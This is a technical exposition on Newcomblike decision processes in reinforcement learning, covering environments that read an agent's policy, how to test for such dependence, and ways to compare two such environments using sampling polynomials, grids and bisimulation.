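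Rewards alone can sometimes reveal policy dependence. In an ordinary environment, a randomising policy earns a weighted average of what deterministic policies earn, so it can't beat all of them. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Bell and colleagues take from Gibbard and Harper, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is already waiting in one of them. Death chooses each city with the probability that the traveller's policy gives it. If survival is worth 10, a traveller who stays with probability p earns 20p(1 − p) on average. Both deterministic policies therefore earn 0 and a coin toss earns 5, so the environment must be reading the policy.

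A tester always needs records from more than one policy to tell whether an environment reads the policy. A single fully mixing policy gives only one set of ratios, with no others to compare them to, so we can read them as the environment factors of an ordinary environment. For example, records of a car that always runs the same careful driving program, however many miles they cover, can't show whether other drivers are responding to the car's moves or to its program.

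### Memory without policy dependence

An environment that remembers the agent's actions can look as if it reads the policy. Suppose a gambling machine has no scanner but counts the pulls of each lever. The left lever pays with probability 0.8 if at least half of the pulls so far, including the current one, were on the left, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Players who favour the left lever do well, as they would on the machine with the scanner. But the history "right, nothing, right, nothing, left, coin" has an environment factor of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049 whatever the player's policy, so this machine is an ordinary environment.

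The best place to look for a difference is the first action, when there is nothing to remember. On the machine with the scanner, the ratio for "left, coin" is 0.8 for a player who chooses left with probability 0.5 and 0.1 for a player who chooses left with probability 0.25. On the machine that counts, the ratio is 0.8 for both players.

Bell and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The careful days have fewer accidents, which more than makes up for the longer journeys. The company then sells large numbers of careful cars. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, so they cut in front of them and stop giving way. Journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues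 cite reports of people bullying timid automated cars in this way.

Whether these drivers make the environment policy-dependent depends on how they know what the car will do. A driver who has just watched the car brake for everyone is responding to its history, while one who has read about the model is responding to its policy, and would do so even on first meeting the car. A driver who has met other cars of the same model could count as either. Those meetings aren't in this car's history, but they are in the fleet's, so if we treat the whole fleet as one agent and record everything it does, this driver is part of an ordinary environment.

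Recommendation systems raise the same question. Bell and colleagues describe a viewer who wants to watch a cat video but doesn't, because they expect it to fill their recommendations with cats. The viewer is responding to the system's rule for future recommendations and would click freely if the system ignored clicks. By contrast, a viewer who avoids cat videos because last week's recommendations were full of them is responding only to history.

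Researchers in *performative reinforcement learning* study similar cases. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describes an environment as a map from each deployed policy π to an MDP with its own transition probabilities and rewards. The environment responds immediately and only to the current policy. Mandal contrasts this with models in which a population responds to the history of past deployments or adjusts gradually to a new one. In those models, a tester whose records begin with the latest deployment could mistake the lingering effects of an earlier policy for a response to the current one.

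Most real environments depend on the agent's policy only in some situations. Bell and colleagues expect most of a self-driving car's surroundings to respond only to the car's actions. The ratio for a history involving only kerbs and traffic lights should therefore stay the same when the policy changes, but the ratio for a history that includes a busy junction may change.

### What the predictor reads

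An NDP allows T and R to depend on the policy in any way. To choose a particular dependence, we have to know what the predictor can access.

| The predictor reads | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| The action the agent is about to take | An ordinary environment, if the agent sees no sign of the prediction before acting |
| The action probabilities | An NDP |
| A few sample runs of the policy | An NDP whose odds change smoothly with the policy |
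| What the agent would do after histories that never occur | An environment that takes the whole policy as an input |
| The source code | An environment that takes the program as an input |

To predict the action of a program that randomises, the predictor needs its random seed, the number that determines all its "random" choices. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, compare knowing a program's probabilities with knowing the action it will select. In their example, Alice is about to play rock-paper-scissors against Bob's robot, which chooses each move with probability 1/3, and she can pay to analyse it first. Learning the probabilities doesn't help her, but learning which move the robot will make lets her win every game.

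If Bob instead chooses at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, either kind of analysis reveals the move. What counts as the policy therefore depends on where the randomness is. Mandal assumes that if a learner draws a new policy from a mixture for each episode, the environment responds to the policy drawn. To model a response to the mixture itself, the environment map would have to take mixtures as inputs.

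A predictor that knows the seed can also make the policy factor wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one exactly when it foresees one-boxing. A participant whose policy is to toss a coin will always take one box on seeing the million, although the policy gives that action probability 1/2. No choice of T and R can represent this, because in an NDP the agent always draws its action with the probabilities the policy gives.

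### Predictors that sample, threshold or guess

In the Newcomb bandit, let f(p) be the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box for a policy that one-boxes with probability p. The policy's average reward is then 10f(p) + 5(1 − p), however the predictor arrives at f.

In Bell and colleagues' version, f(p) = p. A predictor could do this by running the policy once with fresh randomness and copying the result. If it runs the policy three times and predicts the majority choice, f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. The best policy then one-boxes about 91% of the time and earns about 10.2, slightly more than the 10 from always one-boxing, because the gain from occasionally taking the second box outweighs the slightly higher risk of an empty one.

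If the predictor reads p exactly and fills the box whenever p is greater than 1/2, there is no best policy. The average reward above the threshold is 15 − 5p, which approaches 12.5 as p falls towards 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 the box is empty and the reward drops to 2.5. Bell and colleagues therefore work mainly with *continuous* NDPs, in which T and R change continuously with the policy. These always have an optimal policy for a given starting distribution. They argue that continuity is realistic because even a predictor with the source code may be unable to calculate the exact action probabilities, but it can always estimate them by sampling, and the odds that the box is full then depend continuously on the policy.

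Kovařík and colleagues avoid the missing optimum by choosing how to break ties. In their trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she does, the robot either shares the profit, giving each of them $20,000, or steals the money. If Alice can see the robot's probabilities, she gains on average from lending as long as it shares more than 5/6 of the time. At exactly 5/6 she is indifferent, and they assume that she then lends, as Bob prefers. Bob therefore does best with a robot that steals one time in six. But Alice then gains nothing by paying to see the probabilities, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to lend. If she could instead see the result of the robot's random draw, she would refuse whenever it was about to steal, so Bob would gain nothing from a robot that sometimes steals.

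Alice chooses her best response to what she learns, as players in game theory do, but an NDP does not require other agents to do this. Bell and colleagues point out that drivers around a self-driving car probably don't reason well about rare, serious events like crashes, and that they respond to a simplified picture of how the car behaves. The functions T and R can describe these reactions directly, without assuming that the drivers are rational.

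Predictors also make mistakes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* models this with an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. The predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability

$$f(p)=(2\alpha-1)\,p+(1-\alpha).$$

If the agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor samples the policy with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise tosses a coin, then the predictor fills the opaque box with probability f(p) = (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The opaque box holds 10 if filled and the transparent box always holds 1, so the average reward is 10f(p) + (1 − p), which is linear in p with slope 20α − 11. One-boxing is therefore the best policy when α is greater than 0.55, two-boxing is best when α is less than 0.55, and every policy earns the same when α is exactly 0.55.

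The threshold is 0.5 plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which gives 0.75 for Bell and colleagues' prizes and 0.5005 for prizes of $1,000 and $1 million. The test for policy dependence has no such threshold. The ratio for "one box, 10" is f(p), which changes with p unless α is 0.5, so even a poor predictor makes the environment policy-dependent. If the predictor's accuracy is below the threshold, though, the best policy is the same as it would be with no predictor.

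### Histories that never occur

In the NDP version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses only the probabilities of the actions the agent is about to choose between. But in the version with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills the second box if and only if the participant would one-box on seeing it full. Someone who would take both boxes in that case never sees the second box full, so their winnings depend on a choice they never face.

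*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decision-making for agents whose uncertainty can't be represented by a single probability distribution. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses it to study problems like this one. It defines a Newcombian problem as a map from a policy and the observations so far to a distribution over the next observation. The map doesn't need past actions as an input because the policies are deterministic.

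The deterministic test detects the predictor here. One participant might always take both boxes, while another takes both only when the second box is empty. They choose the same action along the history "see an empty box, take both", but that history has probability 1 for the first participant and 0 for the second.

Small changes to the predictor's rule can change the best policy. Suppose the predictor leaves the second box empty if and only if the participant would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take only the second box if it is empty and both if it is full. With this policy the box is always full, so the participant collects $1,001,000. In a noisy variant of the original rule, the predictor fills the box with probability ε for people who would take both. Everyone then sees a full box occasionally, so the records include the behaviour that the predictor responds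 to.

Alexander and colleagues let an environment depend on any aspect of the agent's behaviour. Their *extended environment* is a function that takes the agent itself and the history as inputs and returns the next observation and reward. In one example, the environment gives a reward of 1 at the start if the agent would take action a after a certain history that includes an earlier action b, and 0 otherwise. One agent always takes a. Another takes a except after that history, when it would take b. Neither agent would take the earlier b, so the history can't occur for either of them. They behave identically in every environment, ordinary or extended, but in this one the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.

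Alexander and colleagues call two agents *traditionally equivalent* if they agree on every history that they can produce. They also describe a wrapper, the *reality check*, that makes an agent repeat its first action on any history it could not have produced and leaves its behaviour otherwise unchanged. The wrapped agent is traditionally equivalent to the original, but the wrapper can make an extended environment much more predictable, because the hypothetical behaviour that the rewards depend on becomes trivial.

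Their *Tempting Button* environment shows how standard learning algorithms can fail. On each turn a button appears with probability 1/4. Pushing it gives a reward of 1, and leaving it alone gives −1. When there is no button, the agent gets −1 if it would have pushed one and 1 if it would not. An agent that pushes with probability b averages 0.5 − b per turn, so it should never push, even though pushing a button always gives a higher immediate reward than leaving it alone. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps. Q-learning averaged −0.45 per turn, DQN −0.47, A2C −0.50 and PPO −0.24, while an agent that always pushes averages −0.50.

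An NDP can model Tempting Button. Alexander and colleagues explain that an NDP can use what the agent would do if only the latest observation were different, while an extended environment can use any alternative history. One of their examples rewards an agent for acting as it would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. For a learning agent, that changes the entire past. According to Alexander and Pedersen's *Pseudo-visibility* (2021), an NDP can query the agent's policy at the current step, while an extended environment can use how the agent would act after training it never received.

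Alexander and colleagues run such environments by letting them create untrained copies of the agent. The environment that rewards the agent for ignoring rewards keeps one copy, trains it on the same history with the rewards set to zero, and compares its actions with the real agent's. Other environments need too much computation. One rewards the agent for acting as it would if its history had happened in reverse, which requires training a new copy on the whole reversed history at every step.

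Simulation also requires the copies to behave like the original. Two copies with the same training must act identically within a run. This fails if they share a file or a random number generator. Alexander and Pedersen point out that a query can change the agent. If a policy uses a pseudo-random number generator, each query advances the generator, so the next answer may differ although the agent has learned nothing in between. They recommend giving each policy its own generator and advancing it only during training.

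Alexander and Pedersen also describe a practical use for extended environments in training video game characters. They penalise a character whenever it acts differently from how it would act if the player were invisible. A guard trained this way will ignore the player until the player gets close enough to the treasure that reacting is worth the penalty.

### Predictors that read the code

A predictor that reads source code can tell apart programs that follow the same policy. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games between programs that read each other's code. Its examples use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. CliqueBot, a program that goes back to Moshe Tennenholtz's work in 2004, cooperates if its opponent's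 code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, even if the only difference is a variable's name.

An environment that contains CliqueBot is not an NDP, because its distribution over histories depends on the agent's program and not just its policy. We can still apply the recognition test if we index the distributions by program. If two programs have the same policy but different distributions, the environment reads more than the policy. Alexander and colleagues describe a similar environment, which reads the agent's learning rate and rewards the agent for acting as a copy of itself with half that rate would.

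The program DupocBot depends less on how its opponent is written. It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Rewriting the opponent's code usually leaves its behaviour provable, although the proof may then exceed the length limit.

Few predictors have complete access to the code. Duclaux and colleagues represent partial access with a *transparency map*, which takes the opponent's actual program and returns a probability distribution over programs. The predictor learns only this distribution. If the map always puts probability 1 on the true program, the predictor has full access. If it returns the same distribution for every program, the predictor learns nothing and the game reduces to the ordinary one. Intermediate cases include predictors that can only run the opponent as a black box, or that know only which company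 built it. If the map returns the same distribution for any two programs with the same policy, the environment depends only on the policy and we can drop the programs from the model.

### Causal graphs with a node for the policy

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent policy dependence with causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. In Newcomb's problem, the decision and the prediction both influence the payoff. They are correlated, but neither causes the other. Adding a common cause, such as a predisposition to one-box, can explain the correlation.

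MacDermott and colleagues prefer a more systematic method, which gives every variable a *mechanism* node that sets its probabilities. The decision's mechanism is the policy, so an arrow runs from the policy to the decision. In an ordinary environment, every route from the policy to the observations passes through the decision. Newcomb's problem adds a second route through the prediction, because another arrow runs from the policy to the prediction's mechanism.

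The graph shows two kinds of intervention. Overriding the decision from outside removes the arrow from the policy to the decision and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the payoff is the action value under the policy. Changing the policy changes both the decision and the prediction, so the result is the policy's average reward.

MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment for each kind of effect. To measure the effect of an action, researchers randomly assign actions to similar agents in a way the predictor can't foresee. To measure the effect of a policy, they randomly assign whole policies. The car company ran the first kind of experiment when it chose a driving style each day without telling anyone, but it needed the second kind to decide whether to sell careful cars. It could have sold careful cars in some towns and assertive ones in others, and given drivers time to learn how the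 cars in their town behaved.

The graph also shows why a prediction should depend on the policy and not on the decision. With transparent boxes, the participant sees the result of the prediction, so an arrow runs from the prediction to the decision. An arrow from the decision back to the prediction would create a loop, and a participant who takes one box only when the million is missing would make every prediction wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by having the predictor forecast what the participant would do on seeing a full box, which depends only on the policy. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of always taking both boxes earns $11,000 on average, and a policy of taking one box when it is full and both when it is empty earns $990,010.

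A graph can also include whatever produces the policy. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) adds variables for the agent's model of the world and the decision theory the agent follows, which together determine the action. Sjölander can then define a decision theory's performance by imagining an intervention, such as education, that makes a whole population follow it.

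Drawing a node for the policy does not settle what it means to change the policy. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with two agents with identical source code playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Changing one agent's policy could mean altering the compiled program on one machine, which leaves the other agent unchanged. It could also mean changing what the shared code does wherever it runs, which changes both. Anyone testing an environment for policy dependence faces the same choice. If the company alters the software in one test car but drivers still go by what they have read about the model, they will keep responding to the old policy, and the test will find no policy dependence.

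## Comparing two environments when at least one reads the policy

The definition of equivalence under all policies still makes sense when one or both of the environments μ and ν read the policy. A gambling machine with a scanner, for example, has no single environment factor, but the definition doesn't use one. We can think of each environment as a map from policies to distributions over histories, and the two environments are equivalent if their maps are equal.

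*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines an environment as a map from policies to probability distributions over outcomes. If an environment reads source code, the map has to take programs as inputs, and the comparison is over programs.

The shortcuts for checking the definition no longer work, because the proof that the four tests agree assumes that the environment factor doesn't change with the policy. Unless a source is named, the counterexamples and tests below are calculations from the definitions, not published theorems.

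### Two near matches for Newcomb's problem

In the Newcomb bandit, a participant one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. We can compare it with two ordinary machines. The *fixed machine* always pays 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. The *coin-flip machine* fills the opaque box by tossing a fair coin, so one-boxing is equally likely to pay 0 or 10, and two-boxing 5 or 15.

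| History | Newcomb bandit | Fixed machine | Coin-flip machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, 10 | p² | p | p/2 |
| One box, 0 | p(1 − p) | 0 | p/2 |
| Two boxes, 15 | p(1 − p) | 0 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Two boxes, 5 | (1 − p)² | 1 − p | (1 − p)/2 |
| Average reward | 5 + 5p | 5 + 5p | 10 − 5p |

The fixed machine, the simple machine that fitted the results of both deterministic policies, gives the correct average reward for every policy but the wrong histories for every policy that randomises.

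The two environments also rank the actions in opposite orders. Two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing under any policy in the Newcomb bandit, but 5 less on the fixed machine. The fixed machine gives each policy the correct average reward, so it is a safe model of Newcomb's problem for comparing whole policies, but comparing actions on it leads to the wrong conclusion.

The coin-flip machine has the opposite strengths. All four of its probabilities equal those of the Newcomb bandit at p = 1/2 and for no other policy, since the first row matches only when p is 0 or 1/2 and the last row only when p is 1 or 1/2. Records from a coin-tossing participant will therefore fit the coin-flip machine as well as they fit the Newcomb bandit, however many we collect. But always two-boxing earns an average reward of 10 from the coin-flip machine and 5 from the Newcomb bandit.

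The same problem arises with every stochastic policy, because some environment that doesn't depend on the policy always fits the records of a single policy. Comparing two environments under one policy is therefore not enough to show that they are equivalent, even if that policy gives every action a positive probability.

Some policies are especially uninformative. If an agent one-boxes with probability p = 1/2, the noisy predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* forecasts one-boxing half the time whatever its accuracy, so the agent's records don't show how accurate the predictor is. Any other value of p would reveal the accuracy.

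### How the shortcuts come apart

Checking only deterministic policies works in ordinary environments because a player can make all their random choices before the game starts. This amounts to drawing one deterministic policy at random and following it, and it gives each history the same probability as making the random choices during the game. Game theorists call this Kuhn's theorem. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, explain that it requires *perfect recall*, meaning that the player never forgets an earlier observation or action.

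A simulated agent doesn't have perfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that the real copy generally has no access to the simulated copy's information. If Newcomb's predictor runs the participant's policy once and uses the result as its prediction, the participant in effect chooses twice without knowing which choice is real. A participant who tosses a new coin for each choice can produce any of the four histories of the Newcomb bandit, while one who tosses a single coin in advance and uses the result for both choices gets a reward of 10 or 5, as on the fixed machine.

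Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an absentminded taxi driver, who passes two junctions but can't tell them apart. Turning left at both pays 1, turning left and then right pays 4, and turning right at the first pays 0. A driver who turns left with probability x earns on average

$$x^2+4x(1-x).$$

The expected payoff is greatest at x = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The two deterministic policies earn 1 and 0, so choosing between them at random in advance cannot earn more than 1.

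Checking only fixed sequences of actions is weaker still. Suppose pressing "start" on a machine turns on a red or green light with equal probability, and the player then pulls a lever left or right. The machine scans the player's program to find the probability r of pulling left after red and the probability g of pulling left after green, and it pays a coin with probability 1 − |r − g|. A second machine has the same light and always pays. Every fixed sequence of actions ignores the light, so r = g and both machines always pay. But a player who pulls left on red and right on green never gets a coin from the scanning machine.

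The three pairs of environments pass different tests:

| Pair | Every fixed sequence | Every deterministic policy | One fully mixing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb bandit and fixed machine | Agree | Agree | Disagree, whichever policy it is |
| Newcomb bandit and coin-flip machine | Disagree | Disagree | Agree if p = 1/2 |
| Scanning light machine and machine that always pays | Agree | Disagree | Agree if the policy ignores the light |

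None of the pairs is equivalent under all policies.

### What conditioning on an action means

In an ordinary environment, there is one answer to the question of what would happen if the agent took certain actions. In the Newcomb bandit, the answer to "how likely is the box to be full if the participant one-boxes?" depends on who is asking:

- For a participant who always one-boxes, the probability is 1.
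- For a coin-tosser who happens to one-box, it is 1/2.
- For a habitual two-boxer who one-boxes by mistake, it is 0.

In an ordinary environment these three numbers would be the same, so we could play a fixed sequence of actions once and learn how the environment responds to those actions from any agent. When the environment reads the policy, an instruction to play a given sequence is itself a policy, and by trying it we learn only how the environment responds to agents that follow that instruction.

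Conditioning on the sequence doesn't solve the problem, because the conditional probability depends on the policy that produced the records and is undefined for the habitual two-boxer. Bell and colleagues stipulate a value for the undefined case in their definition of a Newcomblike decision process.

### Equal values, equal histories and equal responses

Comparisons of policy-reading environments can ask for three different things.

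- Two environments have *equal values* if every policy has the same expected return in both.
- They have *equal histories* if every policy has the same distribution over histories in both. This is equivalence under all policies.
- They have *equal responses* if, for every policy, state and action, the next state and reward have the same joint distribution in both, even if the policy never takes that action.

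If the agent starts in the same state and sees the state at each step, equal responses imply equal histories, and equal histories imply equal values because the return is a function of the history. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, the Newcomb bandit and the fixed machine have equal values but not equal histories.

Two environments can produce the same histories under every policy and still respond differently to an action the policy never takes. For example, the Newcomb bandit can be altered so that one-boxing pays 10 instead of 0 under the policy of always two-boxing. This changes no policy's histories, because an agent that always two-boxes never finds out what one-boxing would have paid. But a single deviation to one-boxing would now pay more than two-boxing, which still pays 5. Always two-boxing is therefore ratifiable (each action it takes has the highest value under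 that policy) in the original problem but not in the altered one. The same is true of whether it is performatively stable in Mandal's sense, meaning optimal in the decision process it induces.

This example works only because the value of one-boxing jumps when the participant's probability p of one-boxing reaches 0. One-boxing is worth 10p when p is tiny but positive, and 10 when p = 0. If the responses change continuously with the policy, equal histories do imply equal responses in every state that all fully mixing policies can reach.

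To prove this, take any policy π and any small ε > 0. Let $\pi_\varepsilon$ be the policy that follows π with probability 1 − ε at each step and otherwise chooses an action uniformly at random. Under $\pi_\varepsilon$, the agent reaches the state in question and takes each action there with positive probability, so the distribution over histories determines the distribution of the next state and reward after that action. If two environments have the same distribution over histories, their responses to $\pi_\varepsilon$ are therefore equal. As ε goes to zero, $\pi_\varepsilon$ approaches π, so by continuity their responses to π are also equal.

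The condition about reaching the state matters more here than in an ordinary environment, where all fully mixing policies reach the same states. Suppose a casino has a back room, and a player who chooses the left lever with probability p gets in with probability max(0, 2p − 1). This rule is continuous in p, but a player with p = 1/4 can't get in, and neither can anyone with a similar policy. Two casinos could therefore treat such a player differently in the back room without the difference ever appearing in a history.

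The proof also describes an experiment for measuring the response to an action that a policy never takes. The experimenter makes the agent take the action occasionally and observes what happens as these deviations become rarer. If the agent deviates about once in a thousand plays, collecting enough deviations to estimate the limit accurately can take many plays.

### A finite test for predictors that sample

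There are infinitely many stochastic policies, so a practical test needs some restriction on how the environment can depend on the policy. Continuity alone isn't enough. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box with probability p + 0.04 sin(10πp), where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. It agrees with the ordinary Newcomb predictor when p is any multiple of 0.1, but differs from it by 0.04 at p = 0.05. For any finite list of policies, we could add a similar term that is zero at every policy on the list, so testing only those policies would miss the difference.

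Predictors that work by sampling can't hide a difference in this way. Suppose that a predictor runs the policy k times with fresh randomness, and fills the box with probability $g_j$ if j of the runs one-box. The probability that the participant one-boxes and gets 10 is

$$p\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}g_j.$$

This is a polynomial in p of degree at most k + 1, because the policy is used k times in simulation and once in reality. Tewolde and colleagues give the general rule, which goes back to Piccione and Rubinstein. The expected payoff is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, and its degree is at most the largest number of decisions the player might make before the game ends. If we set the payoff to 1 for a given history and 0 for all others, the expected payoff is the probability of that history, so the rule applies to that probability too.

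Two different polynomials of degree at most k + 1 agree at no more than k + 1 points, so in a one-shot problem with two actions, it is enough to compare the environments at any k + 2 values of p. If the two predictors take different numbers of samples, k is the larger number.

For example, compare a predictor that copies one run of the policy with a predictor that goes by the majority of three runs. They fill the box with probabilities p and 3p² − 2p³. The difference is

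$$3p^2-2p^3-p=p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

which is zero at p = 0, 1/2 and 1. A committed one-boxer, a committed two-boxer and a coin-tosser would all find that the predictors are the same. Here k = 3, so the test requires five values. If we add p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, the difference appears, because at p = 3/4 the predictors fill the box with probabilities 0.75 and about 0.84.

If all the values are strictly between 0 and 1, we need one fewer. Dividing by the probability of the action leaves the probability of the reward given that action, which has degree at most k, so k + 1 values are enough. An ordinary environment has k = 0, so one fully mixing policy is enough, which agrees with the four-test theorem.

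These counts assume that we know the probabilities exactly. If we have to estimate them, the number of plays we need depends heavily on which values of p we choose. By a standard sample-size calculation, about 200 plays at p = 3/4 would usually be enough to tell the majority predictor from the one-run predictor. At p = 0.51, their probabilities differ by only 0.005, so it would take about 100,000 plays.

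### More decisions and longer games

The number of policies to check grows quickly with the number of decisions. The game of three pulls on a two-lever machine has 21 decision points. If a predictor simulates the whole game once before it starts, each of the policy's 21 probabilities appears at most twice in the probability of a history, once for the simulation and once for the real game. To compare the environments, it is then enough to check every combination of three values for each probability, which makes 3²¹, or about 10 billion, policies.

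Choosing a policy at random avoids this. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of policies with no volume, so a policy drawn from a continuous distribution reveals any difference with probability 1. One random policy is therefore enough to compare two environments whose predictors sample, if we can calculate the exact probabilities of its histories. The coin-flip machine misled us only because we tested it at exactly p = 1/2.

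Games of unlimited length need a little more care. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, survey methods for *parametric Markov chains*, whose transition probabilities are polynomials in some unknown parameters. In our case the parameters are the policy's probabilities. The probability of any finite history is still a polynomial, but the probability of eventually reaching a goal may not be. In one of their examples, a process moves from its first state to its second with probability x and otherwise fails. From the second state it returns to the first with probability y and otherwise reaches the goal. The probability of ever reaching the goal is

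$$\frac{x(1-y)}{1-xy}.$$

To compare two such fractions, we can multiply out the denominators and compare polynomials again.

Deciding whether two environments are *nearly* equal for every policy is much harder. An environment that can simulate the agent could run a whole forgetful game in simulation and give the agent the result as its reward. Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can be the expected payoff of some forgetful game, and that deciding whether some policy gets at least a given expected payoff is NP-hard, even if the game is at most three moves long and the player can never tell one decision point from another. If we compare such an environment with one that always gives zero reward, deciding whether some policy gets at least a given amount more in the first than in the second is the same NP-hard problem. Jansen and colleagues report that the corresponding problem for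 parametric Markov chains can be solved in polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed, so the difficulty comes from policies with many separate probabilities.

### A grid for other predictors

If the predictor doesn't work by sampling, we can test a grid of policies and bound what might happen between them. This requires a limit on how fast the environment changes with the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a limit, where the transition probabilities change by at most a constant times the change in the policy.

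The constant for the Newcomb bandit is 2 if we measure the difference between two distributions by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The Newcomb predictor's single run and the participant's real choice are two draws from the policy. If p changes by δ, we can couple the old draws to the new ones so that each changes with probability δ. The history then changes with probability at most 2δ.

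Suppose we compare the Newcomb bandit with another environment that has the same constant. As we move away from a tested policy, the distance between their distributions grows by at most 4 times the distance we move. On a grid of 101 values of p, spaced 0.01 apart, every policy is within 0.005 of a tested one. If the environments agree at all 101 values, their distributions differ by at most 0.02 for any policy. To lower this bound to 0.01, we need 201 values.

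A grid like this quickly becomes impractical for longer games. With 101 values per decision point, two decision points give 10,201 policies, and the 21 decision points of the three-pull game give about 10⁴². The errors from the separate probabilities also add up, so keeping the same guarantee would require a finer grid.

The constant may not exist. Mandal notes that such assumptions are hard to verify and can fail when the environment contains other agents who respond optimally to the learner, because a small change in the policy may switch them to a completely different response. For example, two predictors might both read p exactly, but one fills the box if p is above 0.5 and the other fills it if p is above 0.503. They agree at all 101 values on the grid, but a participant with p = 0.502 earns about 12.5 on average from the first predictor and about 2.5 from the second. The grid therefore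 misses a difference among the most profitable policies, which are just above each predictor's threshold.

Mandal also uses a weaker assumption that offers another way to compare environments. It limits only how far apart the transition probabilities can be under any two policies, and it allows sudden jumps. Suppose the responses of μ vary by at most 0.03 in total variation distance across all policies, and those of ν by at most 0.02. If a test with one fully mixing policy shows that their responses agree, then under any other policy they differ by at most 0.05 at each step in every state the test reached. Over ten steps, the distributions over histories differ by at most 0.5, so the bound is useful only for short games or very small ranges. It might suit the parts of a self-driving car's surroundings that hardly respond to its policy. It is uninformative for Newcomb's problem, where the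 range is 1.

### Matching states separately for each policy

Fixing the policy π turns a Newcomblike decision process into an ordinary MDP, which Mandal calls M(π). We can look for bisimulations in each M(π), but states that are bisimilar under one policy may not be under another.

One option is to compare only what π would experience. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) defines a *π-bisimulation*, which matches two states if, under π, they have the same expected reward and the same probability of moving into each class of matched states. The definition averages over the policy's actions and ignores their names. According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), bisimilar states can fail to be π-bisimilar if π acts differently in them, and states that aren't bisimilar can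 be π-bisimilar if the action probabilities balance the differences.

Castro's definition is too weak to establish equal histories. The Newcomb bandit and the fixed machine each have one state, which always leads back to itself, and their expected reward is 5 + 5p. They are therefore π-bisimilar for every policy. What a matching shows depends on what the matched states must share:

| Matched states share, under π | If the starting states match for every π |
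|---|---|
| Expected reward and next class, averaged over the actions of π | Equal values |
| The joint distribution of action, reward and next class | Equal histories |
| For each action, the joint distribution of reward and next class | Equal responses, at the starting states and all states matched with them |

The last row doesn't require the policy to act alike in matched states. It gives equal histories only if the policy does so.

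Castro also defines a distance between states, for use when they don't match exactly. It is the difference in expected reward under π, plus the discount factor times the distance between the distributions over next states. The expected returns of two states under π differ by at most this distance. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that the original version of the distance takes the worst case over all actions, which makes it slow to compute and too pessimistic for evaluating a single policy. For an environment that reads the policy, we have to recompute the distance in each M(π). With a discount factor of 0, the distance between the Newcomb bandit and the coin-flip machine is |10p − 5|, which is 0 for a coin-tosser and 5 for either deterministic policy.

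Merging two states can be unsafe even if they are bisimilar in every M(π). Suppose an agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability, and each room has its own pair of boxes. In both rooms, the predictor fills the opaque box with the probability that the agent would one-box *in room A*. Whatever the policy, each action has the same expected reward in both rooms, so A and B are bisimilar in every M(π). In an ordinary MDP, we could merge them without losing anything. Here, the best policy is to one-box in A and two-box in B. The opaque box is then always full, and the agent gets 10 in A and 15 in B, an average of 12.5. In the merged model, the agent has to act the same way in both rooms, so it can average at most 10.

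Conversely, two rooms can be exact copies of each other but bisimilar only under policies that act the same way in both. This happens when each room has its own predictor, which reads only what the agent would do in that room. A policy that one-boxes in A and two-boxes in B finds a full box in A and an empty box in B.

The merged model is correct for policies that act the same way in matched states, but it leaves out policies that act differently in them. Whether this causes a loss depends on what the predictor reads. If the predictor fills both boxes with probability equal to the average of the agent's one-boxing probabilities in the two rooms, any policy earns exactly what it would earn by using that average in both rooms, so merging loses nothing.

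We can compare histories without matching states by working with one policy at a time. Once the policy is fixed, the transitions and rewards are ordinary tables, and the linear-algebra method for POMDPs can decide whether that policy gets the same histories in both environments. The product-automaton search of Murjani and Patel can also decide this if the history determines the state. The result covers only the policy used to build the tables. But if the predictors work by sampling and the policy is a rule with finitely many probabilities, one such calculation for a randomly chosen policy decides, with probability 1, whether the histories are the same for every such policy.

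## Deciding which policies the comparison should range over

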